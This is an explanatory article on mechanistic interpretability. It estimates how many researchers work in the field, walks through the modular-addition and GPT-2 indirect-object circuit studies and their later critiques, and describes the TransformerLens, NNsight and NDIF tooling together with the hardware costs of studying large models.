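# Workforce and resource constraints in mechanistic interpretability research

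## What mechanistic interpretability is, and how many people do it

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of machine-learning research that examines and alters a neural network's internal computations to learn how it produces its outputs. Many researchers in the field hope that it will make AI systems safer. The field is small. Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, said in a July 2025 interview for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours that it had only recently grown to "a couple of hundred people". Other estimates are lower or higher, mostly because they count different things.

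### Parameters, activations, features and circuits

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from numbers that an algorithm sets during training. The algorithm feeds the network an example, compares the output with the desired one, and adjusts each number slightly to reduce the error. These numbers are called parameters, or weights, and a large language model has billions of them. When someone types a prompt, the network turns the text into lists of numbers and does simple arithmetic on them. The intermediate results, called activations, change with each prompt, while the parameters stay the same. Researchers who have access to the model can see every parameter and activation, as Nanda pointed out to Wiblin, but they don't know what the numbers mean.

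The arithmetic happens in stages called layers. In the simplest kind of layer, each unit (a "neuron") multiplies every number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products, and passes on the total if it is above zero. Most language models are transformers, whose layers also contain attention heads. An attention head carries information between positions in the text. For each word, it computes how much to draw from each earlier word and copies over a weighted mix. One much-studied type is the induction head. If a text has mentioned "Ms Okafor" and "Ms" appears again, an induction head finds the word after the earlier "Ms" and copies it, "Okafor", as a guess at what comes next.

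A feature is a property of the input, or of the model's reasoning, that the network represents in its activations. A circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out an identifiable computation. *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk Olah gave as a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, describes a circuit in an image classifier called InceptionV1. Units that respond to windows and wheels feed into a unit that responds to cars. The weights connecting them form small grids because position matters in an image. Windows excite the car unit when they are at the top, and wheels excite it when they are at the bottom. Someone who didn't know what the connected units respond to could not interpret these weights.

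Most units are harder to interpret, and many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Olah attributes this to superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction (a particular mix of neurons) instead of its own neuron. Researchers have observed this in toy models, very small networks that they train on an artificial task so they can analyse them completely. When each feature is rarely active, a toy model can fit five features into two dimensions. To separate features in a real model, researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites the model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set.

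A probe is much simpler: a small classifier that a researcher trains on activations to detect whether some information is present. The blog Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a model with three neurons. A researcher records the activations while the model processes text about cats, averages them to get, say, 0.8, 0 and 0.35, and then checks whether the activations on new text point in the same direction.

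A probe can show that a model's activations contain information, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers change the activations and observe the effect on the output, often by activation patching. In Nanda's example, a researcher asks a model which sport Babe Ruth plays and, partway through the computation, replaces some of the activations with those from the same question about Michael Jordan. If the answer changes from baseball to basketball, those activations carried the fact. Neuroscientists cannot do this because they cannot rerun a brain under identical conditions with one thing changed.

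### What the research needs

The work takes trained people, compute, software and access to a model's internals. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and do everything described above. Developers of frontier models, the most capable of their time, usually keep the internals closed, so outsiders can only send in text and get text back. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the field, that studying mechanisms requires both seeing the activations and changing them, and that outsiders often can do neither.

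Compute is the amount of processing a project uses, measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP) or hours on graphics processors (GPUs). Projects vary enormously in how much they need. Olah thinks the field's value for safety depends largely on superposition, and he told his audience that people can make progress on it without much compute. Extracting millions of features from a large model with a sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes a great deal of compute.

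Ordinary machine-learning libraries will run a model, but reading or replacing its intermediate computations is fiddly. In *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda (2022) pointed newcomers to TransformerLens, a library he wrote to make those operations quick on language models. He also graded the 200 problems by difficulty. The easiest would take a beginner, after some preparation, between a few days and two weeks, while harder ones could fill an internship of two or three months. (He has since marked the list as out of date.) Beginners can therefore start quickly, but becoming good takes longer. Nanda warns in the same post that research skill is hard to acquire without a mentor, that doctorates take years to teach it, and that mentors are hard to find. Training programmes such as MATS and ARENA try to shorten the time this takes.

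### Counting the people

The earliest figure is vague. Wiblin writes that the field went from "a handful of researchers five years ago to hundreds today", which puts the handful at around 2020. Neither he nor Nanda gives a method, though Nanda is well placed to guess. He is guessing the number of people, not full-time posts.

In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, Stephen McAleese (2025) estimated the number of full-time equivalents (FTEs) at each technical AI safety organisation, counting two half-time researchers as one FTE. He checked each group's team page, LinkedIn and recent publications, then made what he calls "an intuitive guess". He arrived at 604 FTEs at 67 active organisations, roughly double his estimate of 300 for 2022. His table lists ten of the organisations under interpretability, with 122 FTEs between them, about a fifth of the total. Anthropic has 40, the start-up Goodfire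 29, the non-profit Transluce 15, David Bau's university group 12 and the research organisation Timaeus 8; five smaller groups share the remaining 18.

The interpretability total of 122 FTEs undercounts some organisations and overcounts others, because McAleese assigns each organisation to only one category. McAleese puts Google DeepMind's 30 FTEs under miscellaneous safety research, so the total leaves out Nanda's team. It includes all 40 of Anthropic's FTEs, although Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists interpretability as one of thirteen safety teams there.

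Readers of McAleese's post mostly thought his numbers were too low. One put Google DeepMind's safety team at more than 40. Another noticed that the new dataset had raised the figures for past years, took this as a sign that his counts initially miss people, and inferred that the current total was probably 50 to 100 percent higher than he reported. Applied to the interpretability groups, that correction gives between 183 and 244 people, close to Nanda's guess, though the match may be luck. McAleese replied that part of the upward revision came from a change of method, because his new model assumes that every organisation has had its present staff in every year since its founding. That assumption inflates the early years, so the growth rate he fits, 21 percent a year for technical safety as a whole, is probably too low.

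Arb Research divides the field by research agenda instead of by employer. Its reviewers describe themselves as non-specialists in almost all of it, used only public information, and spent about two hours on each entry. Their ranges for interpretability are these:

| Agenda | What the work involves | Estimated FTEs |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | Working out circuits and testing them | 100–200 |
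| Sparse coding | SAEs and related methods | 50–100 |
| Monitoring concepts | Finding directions for concepts such as deception, and watching them | 50–100 |
| Activation engineering | Changing activations to steer a model's output | 20–100 |
| Pragmatic interpretability | Probes and other light tools, applied to concrete safety problems | 30–60 |
| Data attribution | Tracing behaviour back to training examples | 30–60 |
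| Other interpretability | Work that fits nowhere else | 30–60 |
| Lie and deception detectors | Detecting false or deceptive statements | 10–50 |
| Learning dynamics | How structure forms during training | 10–50 |
| Representation structure and geometry | The shapes that representations take | 10–50 |
| Extracting latent knowledge | Reading out what a model knows but does not state | 20–40 |
| Model diffing | Comparing a model before and after further training | 10–30 |
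| Causal abstractions | Matching a network to a simpler causal model | 10–30 |
| Human inductive biases | Links between machine and human learning | 4 |

The column adds up to somewhere between 384 and 934, but the sum is unreliable. A careful FTE count would divide each person's time among agendas so that the rows could be added, but the names listed make it doubtful that this was done. Nanda appears under five agendas. Pragmatic interpretability and "other interpretability" have the same range and the same list of ten names, including the philosopher David Chalmers and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, neither of whom can be doing this research full time. The table does show how much the total depends on which agendas are included. The top row alone, the work closest to the classic idea of finding circuits, covers about as many people as McAleese's whole interpretability category.

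### Who counts as a mechanistic interpretability researcher

Some of the disagreement comes from the difference between counting staff and counting authors. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's page on the pragmatic agenda, *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025), lists three publications, one of which is a study of how to audit language models for hidden objectives. Its 35 authors include the people whom Arb Research names beside four Anthropic teams: interpretability, alignment evaluations, stress-testing and scalable alignment. Counting authors would give 35 interpretability researchers from that paper alone, while counting full-time posts would give a smaller number, depending on how the four teams spent the rest of their year.

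McAleese's count can also undercount university researchers. It started from a list of known AI safety organisations, so it can easily miss someone who studies the inside of language models in an ordinary computer-science department. For example, the survey by Barez and colleagues has 27 authors, several of them from the University of Edinburgh, Tel Aviv University and the Technion, none of which has an entry in McAleese's table.

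The rest of the disagreement is over the word "mechanistic". In 2022 Nanda defined the field narrowly, as reverse engineering, which meant recovering a human-readable algorithm from a working network. In the 2025 interview he defined it much more broadly, as using a model's internals to understand it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey et al., 2025) also describes the field broadly, as aiming to understand the computational mechanisms behind a network's capabilities in order to achieve scientific and engineering goals.

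Barez and colleagues propose a stricter test, which requires an analysis to engage with model internals and to support causal claims by intervening on them, for instance by patching or deleting a component. A probe alone fails because it shows only a correlation, but it passes if a researcher uses the direction it found to change the model's behaviour. Data attribution generally fails too, so applying the test would remove a row of 30 to 60 FTEs from the table above. It would also split the lie-detection row, because some of those detectors don't use the model's internals. The survey also cites Saphra and Wiegreffe's 2024 paper *Mechanistic?* for the complaint that the literature uses the term inconsistently.

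This affects estimates of the field's growth as well as its size. Well before 2020, researchers in language processing and computer vision were separately studying the internals of networks under other names. Barez and colleagues describe a wave of probing work between 2016 and 2019, in which researchers tested whether a model's activations contained information about grammatical categories or sentence length. Wiblin's "handful" excludes these researchers, but today's hundreds would include many of them because the scattered communities have gradually adopted the newer label. Some of the growth therefore comes from new people and some from relabelling, and the estimates do not separate the two. The evidence seems to support a figure of a couple of hundred full-time researchers in the narrower field. Including part-time contributors, doctoral students and people doing neighbouring kinds of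 work brings the number to several hundred, and these sources do not justify a more precise estimate.

### Against the rest of machine learning

The available comparisons with the wider workforce are shares rather than headcounts. According to Arb Research, safety teams make up less than 5 percent of staff at each of five large AI companies, and less than 1 percent at the lowest, and interpretability accounts for only part of those teams. The same review estimates that more than 500 FTEs work, "in some sense", on training models to behave better by adjusting their outputs, at least two and a half times its highest estimate for reverse engineering. A reader of McAleese's post argued that the number of researchers who make models more capable is growing by 30 to 40 percent a year, faster than safety's 21 percent. He was comparing graphs from different sources, and the 21 percent is itself uncertain,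 so the gap may be smaller than it looks.

The main limit on the number of researchers could be salaries, a shortage of mentors, closed models or expensive hardware. Each calls for a different remedy. More money, for example, does little if nobody is free to supervise new recruits. People also disagree about whether the number is too low. Wiblin summarises Nanda as thinking that the field still needs people but is probably too popular relative to other AI safety research.

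How much these few people can learn with little compute depends on whether findings from small models hold in large ones. Researchers found induction heads in two-layer models, and in 2022 Nanda wrote that the same heads seemed to recur in every model studied. If that is typical, a student with one graphics processor can contribute a great deal, and a shortage of compute matters less than a shortage of students. Astral Codex Ten gives a less encouraging account of SAEs, whose methods gave clear results on an artificially simple model with 512 neurons but disappointed when researchers applied them to real language models. On that account, the small-model result was real, but large models still had to be studied directly by people with the necessary access and hardware.

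## Modular addition and GPT-2 small: what can be learned on one graphics processor

Two studies from 2022 and 2023 became templates for cheap interpretability research. Neel Nanda and four co-authors worked out how a toy model does modular addition. Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, traced how GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, predicts which of two people a sentence will name next. Both models are small enough to study on one graphics processor. Later researchers have corrected parts of both accounts.

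### Addition on a circle

Modular addition is addition that wraps around, as hours do on a clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, so 100 + 50 gives 150 − 113 = 37. The model receives two numbers, a and b, and computes a score (a logit) for each of the 113 possible answers c. Its answer is the c with the highest score.

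Only 12,769 such sums exist. The researchers trained the model on 30 percent of them and tested it on the rest. The model soon memorised the training sums, getting all of them right while failing on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100 percent. Researchers at OpenAI had discovered this delayed jump and called it grokking. Nanda wanted to know what the network was computing after the jump.

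He found that the network uses trigonometry. It first maps each number a to a point on a circle with coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa), where the frequency w is 2πk/113 for some whole number k. If k is 14, adding 1 to a moves the point 14/113 of the way around the circle. Adding 113 returns the point to where it began, so the network needs no separate step for the wrap-around.

The network must then add the two angles, but it has only their sines and cosines. Its attention heads and neurons multiply and combine these according to two school identities:

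cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

The last step compares the result with every possible answer c, using a third identity:

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)

This cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is the correct answer. With one frequency, the best wrong answer scores 0.998, which is too close to 1 for the cosine to be much use. The network uses five frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds the five cosines. They all peak at the correct answer and partly cancel elsewhere. With equal weights, the correct answer would score 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6.

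### The evidence, and what it showed about grokking

The first clue was that activations throughout the network rose and fell periodically as the inputs changed. Many algorithms could produce periodic activations, so Nanda and colleagues checked the individual steps. They looked in the neurons' activations for the sums of angles that the first two identities should produce, and the predicted waves explained 93 to 98 percent of the variance in the relevant directions. The five cosines together explained 95 percent of the variance in the final scores. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency.

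The strongest evidence came from ablation, which means deleting or overwriting part of a computation to see how the results change. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output made the network much worse, while removing everything else reduced its error by 70 percent, so the parts of the output that the account leaves out were mostly noise. When the researchers deleted the ten directions (a sine and a cosine for each frequency) through which the neurons should influence the answer, the network did worse than uniform guessing.

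Once the researchers knew the final algorithm, they could look for it earlier in training. They measured how well the network did using only the five frequencies, and how well it did on the training sums without them. For the first 1,400 passes, the network only memorised the training sums. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, the trigonometric circuit formed gradually, although accuracy on unseen sums hardly changed. Weight decay, a training penalty on large parameters, then removed the memorised answers, and accuracy on unseen sums jumped.

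According to Barez and colleagues, researchers have demonstrated such progress measures most completely in grokking. They also describe a later explanation of grokking, by Varma and others, in which memorising and generalising circuits compete and weight decay favours the more efficient one. That theory predicted two new effects, "ungrokking" and "semi-grokking", which experiments confirmed. Researchers have to understand the finished circuit before they can use progress measures to track its formation, and Nanda and colleagues could not use the measures to predict when the jump would come.

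### Clocks and pizzas

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Clock and the Pizza* that transformers can do modular addition in more than one way. They trained networks to add modulo 59 and compared a standard one-layer transformer with a version whose attention was constant. The standard network used Nanda's method, which they named the clock. The other also placed the numbers on a circle, but then added them differently.

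The alternative is called the pizza. The network averages the two points to get their midpoint, which lies inside the circle. For all pairs with the same sum, these midpoints lie on one line through the centre, so the network can find the answer by working out which thin slice of the circle the midpoint falls in. The pizza needs only absolute values, which ordinary neurons compute easily, whereas the clock has to multiply its inputs together, which attention makes possible.

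The pizza method also has a distinctive weakness when a and b sit on nearly opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is then close to the centre, where all the slices meet. The correct answer's score should therefore shrink by a factor of |cos(w(a−b)/2)|, and in the constant-attention network it did. With only one circle left, that network got 32.8 percent of sums right, failing at particular values of a−b. With three circles, which fail at different values, it got 91.4 percent.

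For each circle, the pizza formula explained about 99 percent of the variance in the network's outputs. The clock formula, which was wrong for this network, still explained about 75 percent, so a researcher who accepted a fairly good fit could have reported the wrong algorithm.

Zhong and colleagues then trained many more networks while varying the strength of attention and the width of the layers. Networks with stronger attention tended to learn the clock, and those with wider layers tended to learn the pizza, with a fairly sharp boundary between them. Some networks may have mixed the two. Many used neither. Only 34 percent of the one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles, as did 6 to 12 percent of those with two to four layers. Zhong and colleagues left the other solutions mostly unexplained.

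None of this overturns Nanda's account of the network he studied, but it would be a mistake to generalise from it. Finding that out took a great many training runs, which is practical when each network is tiny. Nanda's network has about 226,000 parameters, judging by the dimensions in his paper. By a standard rule of thumb, its whole training run took around 6 × 10^14 FLOP, which a graphics processor at full speed could complete in perhaps a minute.

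### Predicting a name in GPT-2 small

Unlike a toy network, which performs a single task, GPT-2 small learned from ordinary text and has to handle whatever people write, so it was not obvious that anyone could isolate a simple algorithm inside it. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) examined a narrow task that seemed likely to have one. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". The task is called indirect object identification (IOI) because Mary is the indirect object.

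The researchers generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. They measured performance by the logit difference, which is the correct name's score minus the wrong name's. Across 100,000 sentences, the difference averaged 3.56, which corresponds to rating the correct name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one. The correct name scored higher 99.3 percent of the time.

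To find which of the model's 144 attention heads (12 in each of 12 layers) were responsible, they relied on activation patching and a refinement of it. The basic procedure goes like this:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and note the logit difference.
2. Run it on a corrupted sentence, the same except that it contains three unrelated names, and save each head's output.
3. Run the original sentence again, but overwrite one head's output with the saved one. Let all later layers recompute as usual.
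4. Note how far the logit difference has fallen. A large fall means that the head carried information the answer depends on.
5. Repeat for every head, and average over many sentences.

Researchers can also patch in the opposite direction, inserting activations from the original sentence into the corrupted run to see which ones restore the answer.

Basic patching cannot distinguish a head that affects the answer directly from one that affects it through other heads. Wang and colleagues therefore introduced path patching, which passes the altered output only along chosen connections. They first found the heads that directly affected the model's output, then looked for the heads that affected those, and so on back through the layers.

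They ended up with 26 heads in seven classes:

| Class of head | What it does in the example |
|---|---|
| Previous token | Copies information about each word to the position after it |
| Duplicate token | Detects that "John" has appeared before, and records where |
| Induction | Does the same job, using what the previous-token heads copied |
| S-inhibition | Steers the name movers away from "John", the subject |
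| Name mover | Attends to the remaining name, "Mary", and copies it to the output |
| Negative name mover | Pushes the score of the copied name down |
| Backup name mover | Takes over the copying if the name movers are removed |

Together these heads carry out a simple algorithm that lists the names, removes any that appears twice, and outputs what is left. The name movers are the best-understood part. When the researchers simulated a name mover attending fully to a name, that name was among the head's top five outputs over 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head.

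The circuit also uses induction heads in an unexpected way. They normally copy a word that followed an earlier match, but here they supply the position of the first "John". The negative name movers work against the correct answer, and the researchers could only guess that this keeps the model from being overconfident. The researchers expected the circuit to fail when they knocked out all three name movers at once, but the logit difference fell by only 5 percent because the backup heads took over.

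That last result shows that the method can mislead. If removing a part barely changes the output, the part may be irrelevant, or something else may be compensating for its removal.

### How good is the circuit?

In one of several tests of the explanation, Wang and colleagues measured faithfulness by ablating everything outside the circuit and checking whether its 26 heads could still do the task. They replaced each outside head's output with its average over sentences with three unrelated names, which removes information about who is who but keeps the grammar. The logit difference fell by 0.46, so the circuit kept 87 percent of the full model's performance.

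Faithfulness was a weak test, because a circuit can score well while leaving out parts that the model uses. A cruder circuit, without the backup or negative heads, came within 0.1 of the full model, closer than the proposed circuit did.

The completeness test checks whether the circuit contains everything that matters. If it does, removing any group of heads should have the same effect on the circuit as on the whole model. The effects matched for random groups and for whole classes of heads. But when the researchers searched step by step for the groups that would produce the largest mismatch, they found gaps of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the original logit difference of 3.56. They acknowledged that the circuit failed this test, the hardest one. The circuit passed a third test, for unnecessary parts, because each head contributed at least 1 percent of the original difference, though some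 contributed little more.

"Interpretability in the Wild" also tested a prediction based on the circuit. If the model works by ruling out repeated names, repeating "Mary" as well should confuse it. When a sentence about Mary having a good day was added, the model preferred the wrong name 23 percent of the time, up from under 1 percent. An extra mention of John had no such effect. This is decent evidence that the account gets the main idea right, although the paper concedes that someone could have found this weakness without it.

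Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, re-examined the 87 percent figure and found that it depended heavily on choices that had looked minor. Wang's team had defined their circuit by the connections between heads but tested it by ablating whole heads. Ablating connections instead gave much higher scores, with a median well above 100 percent in the version closest to the original hypothesis. Replacing activations with those from another sentence, instead of an average, lowered the score, as did ablating at every word position.

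The result also depends on the order of the arithmetic. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences and then took a percentage. Calculating a percentage for each sentence and then averaging gives a substantially higher figure. The individual percentages varied enormously, and a few were in the tens of thousands, which can happen when the full model's logit difference, the divisor, is close to zero. The circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences.

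Miller and colleagues argue that some of these choices have no correct answer, because the ablation partly defines the task. Setting a head's output to zero also removes the information that a name should come next, while replacing it with an average keeps that information. The two methods can therefore pick out different circuits, each correct for its own version of the task. The team checked this on tiny transformers compiled from known programs. Three automatic methods for finding circuits had seemed to miss parts of the correct circuit, but all three recovered it perfectly once the reference circuit assumed the same kind of ablation as the methods did.

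The model is also worse at the task than the 99.3 percent figure suggests. That figure counts every case where the model ranks the correct name above the other name, even if it ranks some third word above both. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) puts GPT-2 small's accuracy on the task at about 80 percent. *GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI* reports that, across all 9 million sentences that fit half of the original templates, the model fails for a noticeable share of names, including Lisa. The circuit explained the model's average success, so it reveals little about why the model fails on Lisa.

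### Five seconds of computing, months of work

The compute for the basic patching experiment is easy to estimate. Running a language model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, a token being a word or piece of a word. GPT-2 small has about 124 million parameters. One hundred prompts of 15 tokens make 1,500 tokens, so one run over all of them costs about 3.7 × 10^11 FLOP. Patching each of the 144 heads in turn requires 144 such runs:

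2 × 124,000,000 × 1,500 × 144 ≈ 5 × 10^13 FLOP

That takes about five seconds at 10^13 operations a second, a plausible speed for an ordinary graphics card. Real code wastes some of the card's capacity, and path patching needs extra runs. Even so, a hundred sweeps of this size would take under ten minutes, and all 9 million sentences would take about an hour.

Compute did limit one part of the study. A full completeness test would try every possible group of the 26 heads, about 67 million, which the authors considered intractable. At the same speed and with 100 prompts per group, it would take one card roughly two months. But the partial search had already found groups on which the circuit failed, and an exhaustive search could only have found more.

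The human labor is much harder to measure, since neither paper reports hours. Nanda and colleagues say only that their analysis took "significant amounts of manual effort". When he announced the first version in August 2022, Nanda wrote in *Interlude* that he had left Anthropic "a few months ago" and had since split his time between a break and independent research, so his own work up to that point took at most a few months. Early on, Tom Lieberum built a minimal version of the set-up and found the periodic patterns inside the network. His three other coauthors on the January 2023 paper between them checked further network designs and random starting points and worked on the framing and writing. Wang's paper has five authors and mentions time only to explain why they skipped some checks on the duplicate-token and induction heads. Even one month of full-time work is more than 100,000 times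 as long as the five-second sweep.

Not just anyone could have done this work in a month. In the paper's acknowledgements, Nanda thanks Anthropic's interpretability team, and especially Chris Olah, for mentorship without which the investigation "would never have happened". Replicating the result is easier but still takes preparation. In *Grokking Modular Addition*, Balcells (2024) describes replicating it with a fellow learner after they had worked through most of the ARENA course, and finding it harder than the rest of the material.

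Both cases have since become standard teaching examples. TransformerLens uses the name-prediction task in its demonstration notebook. The circuit is so well known that GPT-5 can describe it. The GPT-5 description printed in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) gets the main classes of head right but credits the work to the wrong organisation.

However, the researchers had picked problems that suited their methods. Nanda later reviewed his original post, *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, and wrote that interpretability was "unusually easy" on a model so small and a task so clean, that some details of even this model remained unexplained, and that people often overrate the result. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up, Wang and colleagues again found a small set of heads driving the answer, but some of them did not attend to either name.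 These results don't settle whether similar findings hold in much larger models. Even if they do, analyzing those models takes work that Nanda and colleagues thought would probably have to be automated.

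## TransformerLens, NNsight and NDIF: software and shared access to large models

The five-second patching sweep over GPT-2 small requires software that can access the model's intermediate steps. Nanda's TransformerLens library suits small models on a researcher's own machine. The NNsight library can also send experiments to the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a publicly funded service that hosts models too large for most university groups to run.

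### Reaching the intermediate steps

Most researchers get open-weight models from Hugging Face, a company that hosts them and publishes code for running them. That code, which uses the general-purpose machine-learning framework PyTorch, takes a prompt and returns a score for every possible next token. It discards most activations as soon as the next step of the computation has used them, which saves memory.

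Fast attention code fuses several steps into one GPU operation, so some intermediate results are never stored separately, including the full table of how much each word draws on each earlier word. The code also tends to process all of a layer's attention heads together, so a researcher who wants one head's output has to know which part of a long list of numbers belongs to it.

PyTorch lets researchers copy or overwrite a model's activations with hooks. A hook is a function that the researcher attaches to some part of the model, and PyTorch runs it whenever the model reaches that part. But model families name and arrange their parts differently, so hooks written for GPT-2 will not work on Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models. TransformerLens puts hooks at the intermediate steps in advance and gives them the same names in every model. It can also cache all the activations from a run.

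Here is a small patching experiment on the name-prediction task from the previous section:

```python
from transformer_lens.model_bridge import TransformerBridge

model = TransformerBridge.boot_transformers("gpt2")
place = "blocks.8.hook_in"

_, saved = model.run_with_cache(
    "When Anna and Paul went to the store, Mark gave a drink to")

def patch(activation, hook):
    activation[:, -1] = saved[place][:, -1]
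    return activation

scores = model.run_with_hooks(
    "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to",
    fwd_hooks=[(place, patch)])
```

The first run saves the activations for the corrupted sentence. The second processes the original sentence but replaces the last word's activations with the saved ones at the input to the ninth of the model's twelve layers (numbered from 0). Repeating this for every layer and word, which a laptop can do, gives a rough map of where the model carries the information it needs.

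### TransformerLens and its maintainers

TransformerLens has worked best on models of up to about 9 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, a model of that size takes up 18 GB, so it fits on one good GPU with room left for the cache. In Llama 3.1 8B, each of the 1,024 attention heads adds a table of a million numbers to the cache for a 1,000-token prompt. Those tables alone take up about 2 GB per prompt, compared with about 65 KB for a 15-token sentence in GPT-2 small.

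For a model with 7 billion parameters, speed gives little reason to prefer one library to another. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, timed four libraries on Google's Gemma 7B. TransformerLens took 22 seconds to load the model and the others about 6, probably because TransformerLens converts the parameters into its own format. Once the model was loaded, each library took between 0.20 and 0.23 seconds to patch a batch of 32 name-prediction sentences.

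TransformerLens converted every model to its own single implementation so that an experiment written for one model would work on the rest. Each time a new architecture (arrangement of a model's parts) appeared, a contributor had to program whatever it did differently, rearrange the downloaded parameters to fit, and check that the outputs matched the original model's. In *TransformerLens 3.0*, Larson (2026) called this work the biggest pain point in earlier versions and reported that support for new models had lagged behind the field while requests for them kept growing.

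Version 3, which Larson released in April 2026, leaves Hugging Face's code in place and attaches hooks to it through an adapter. The adapter maps parts of the original model to a standard set of components, such as attention and normalisation. Contributors now write an adapter for each new architecture instead of reimplementing it, and run tests that compare its outputs with the original's. The release supported 48 architectures and 9,000 models, compared with roughly two dozen model families when version 2 began. Larson is also building a tool that uses Claude, Anthropic's language model, to draft new adapters.

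The longer list did not make large models accessible, however. At its release, the new loading system, unlike the old one, could not split a model across several GPUs. It also could not yet load quantised models, which use fewer bits per parameter. Larson planned to add both features within about three months.

The new version also gives researchers some different internal values for the same model. The old one adjusted the model's parameters on loading, for instance by merging some normalisation steps into neighbouring weights, which altered some internal values but not the model's predictions. Version 3 keeps the original parameters unless the user switches on a compatibility mode, so anyone repeating an old experiment has to know about the setting.

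TransformerLens, one of the field's standard tools, still seems to depend heavily on one engineer at a time, although many contributors fix bugs and write adapters. Bryce Meyer, a software engineer with nearly 15 years' experience, introduced himself to users in *TransformerLens 2.0*, when the second version was released. When he needed to step back, his former colleague Jonah Larson, a software engineer with a background in business software, took over as primary maintainer in February 2026. Larson had started contributing only the previous autumn. To pay for the redesign, the project appealed for funding on Manifund, a site where donors support individual projects. Manifund's *TransformerLens Bridge Funding* describes a working proof of concept that needed more time to finish.

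### The memory a large model needs

Better software cannot make a large model fit on a small machine. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up

405,000,000,000 × 2 bytes = 810 GB

Nvidia's A100 and H100, the high-end GPUs that well-equipped laboratories use, come with 80 GB of memory. A typical server has eight of them, or 640 GB. Llama 405B needs at least eleven, and therefore a second server, before the researcher has saved a single activation. The same sum for other models gives:

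| Model | Parameters | Memory at 2 bytes each | 80 GB GPUs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 124 million | 0.25 GB | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 16 GB | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 billion | 140 GB | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 810 GB | 11 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | 1,342 GB | 17 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 25 |

Quantisation lowers these figures. At one byte per parameter, Llama 405B would fit on six GPUs, though rounding the parameters changes the model slightly. Researchers also have to split the model across the GPUs and write experiments that work on the separate pieces. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues think that a group with A100s or H100s can manage models of up to 70 billion parameters, and that working with larger ones is much more technically complex.

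Computation is less of an obstacle. Running 100 prompts of 15 tokens through Llama 405B takes about 1.2 × 10^15 FLOP. The model has 16,128 attention heads, so patching each in turn on all 100 prompts would take about 2 × 10^19 FLOP. Sixteen GPUs that each sustain 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second would finish in about 50 minutes. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, this would cost less than $40.

But working out a circuit takes more than one sweep. Researchers study the results, write more code and try again. If the model stays loaded for a month while they do this, the same sixteen GPUs cost $28,800 and are idle for most of that time. Several groups could take turns using one copy of the model, as long as their experiments did not interfere with one another.

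### Sending the experiment to the model

NNsight and NDIF make that kind of sharing possible. NNsight records the operations a researcher wants to perform on a model and runs them later. In an example from Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, the researcher gives Llama 3.1 8B the prompt "The truth is the" and sets three neurons to 10, which makes the model continue with a word like "lie". This takes six lines of code with ordinary PyTorch hooks and three with NNsight. Adding `remote=True` sends the experiment to NDIF.

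In the 2024 design, the experiment then went through these steps:

1. NNsight turns each operation in the researcher's code into a node of an intervention graph, a map of which operation needs the result of which.
2. Some links in the graph carry activations from the model to the researcher's operations, and others carry the altered values back into the model.
3. NNsight converts the graph to text and sends it to NDIF, where the model is already in memory.
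4. The server runs the model. At each linked point, it performs the researcher's operations before letting the model continue. If the model is spread over several GPUs, the server first assembles the pieces of the activation and afterwards splits them up again.
5. The server sends back only the values that the researcher asked to save.

The graph cannot contain loops. A researcher can use an activation from layer 5 to change layer 20, but not the reverse, because the model has already finished layer 5 by the time it computes layer 20.

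Sending a graph is safer than sending a program. Anthropic's internal system, Garçon, lets its researchers run any code inside a large model. According to Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, this makes it unsafe for two people to share a copy of the model, so each user needs their own. NDIF's users can share one because their graphs leave the original model unchanged. In the 2024 version, users took turns, and the developers planned to let the server process several users' experiments in the same run.

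NNsight has since changed how it works. The version documented in NDIF's *nnsight* captures the researcher's code and runs it in a separate thread, which waits whenever it needs an activation that the model hasn't computed yet. The code must therefore access layers in the order the model runs them. The three-line experiment looks much the same to the user.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared running models through NDIF with running them on a university computing node. Larger models took longer to load on the node, while NDIF already had them loaded. Sending an experiment to NDIF over the network added a roughly constant delay. On their set-up, NDIF was faster for models of 3 billion parameters or more.

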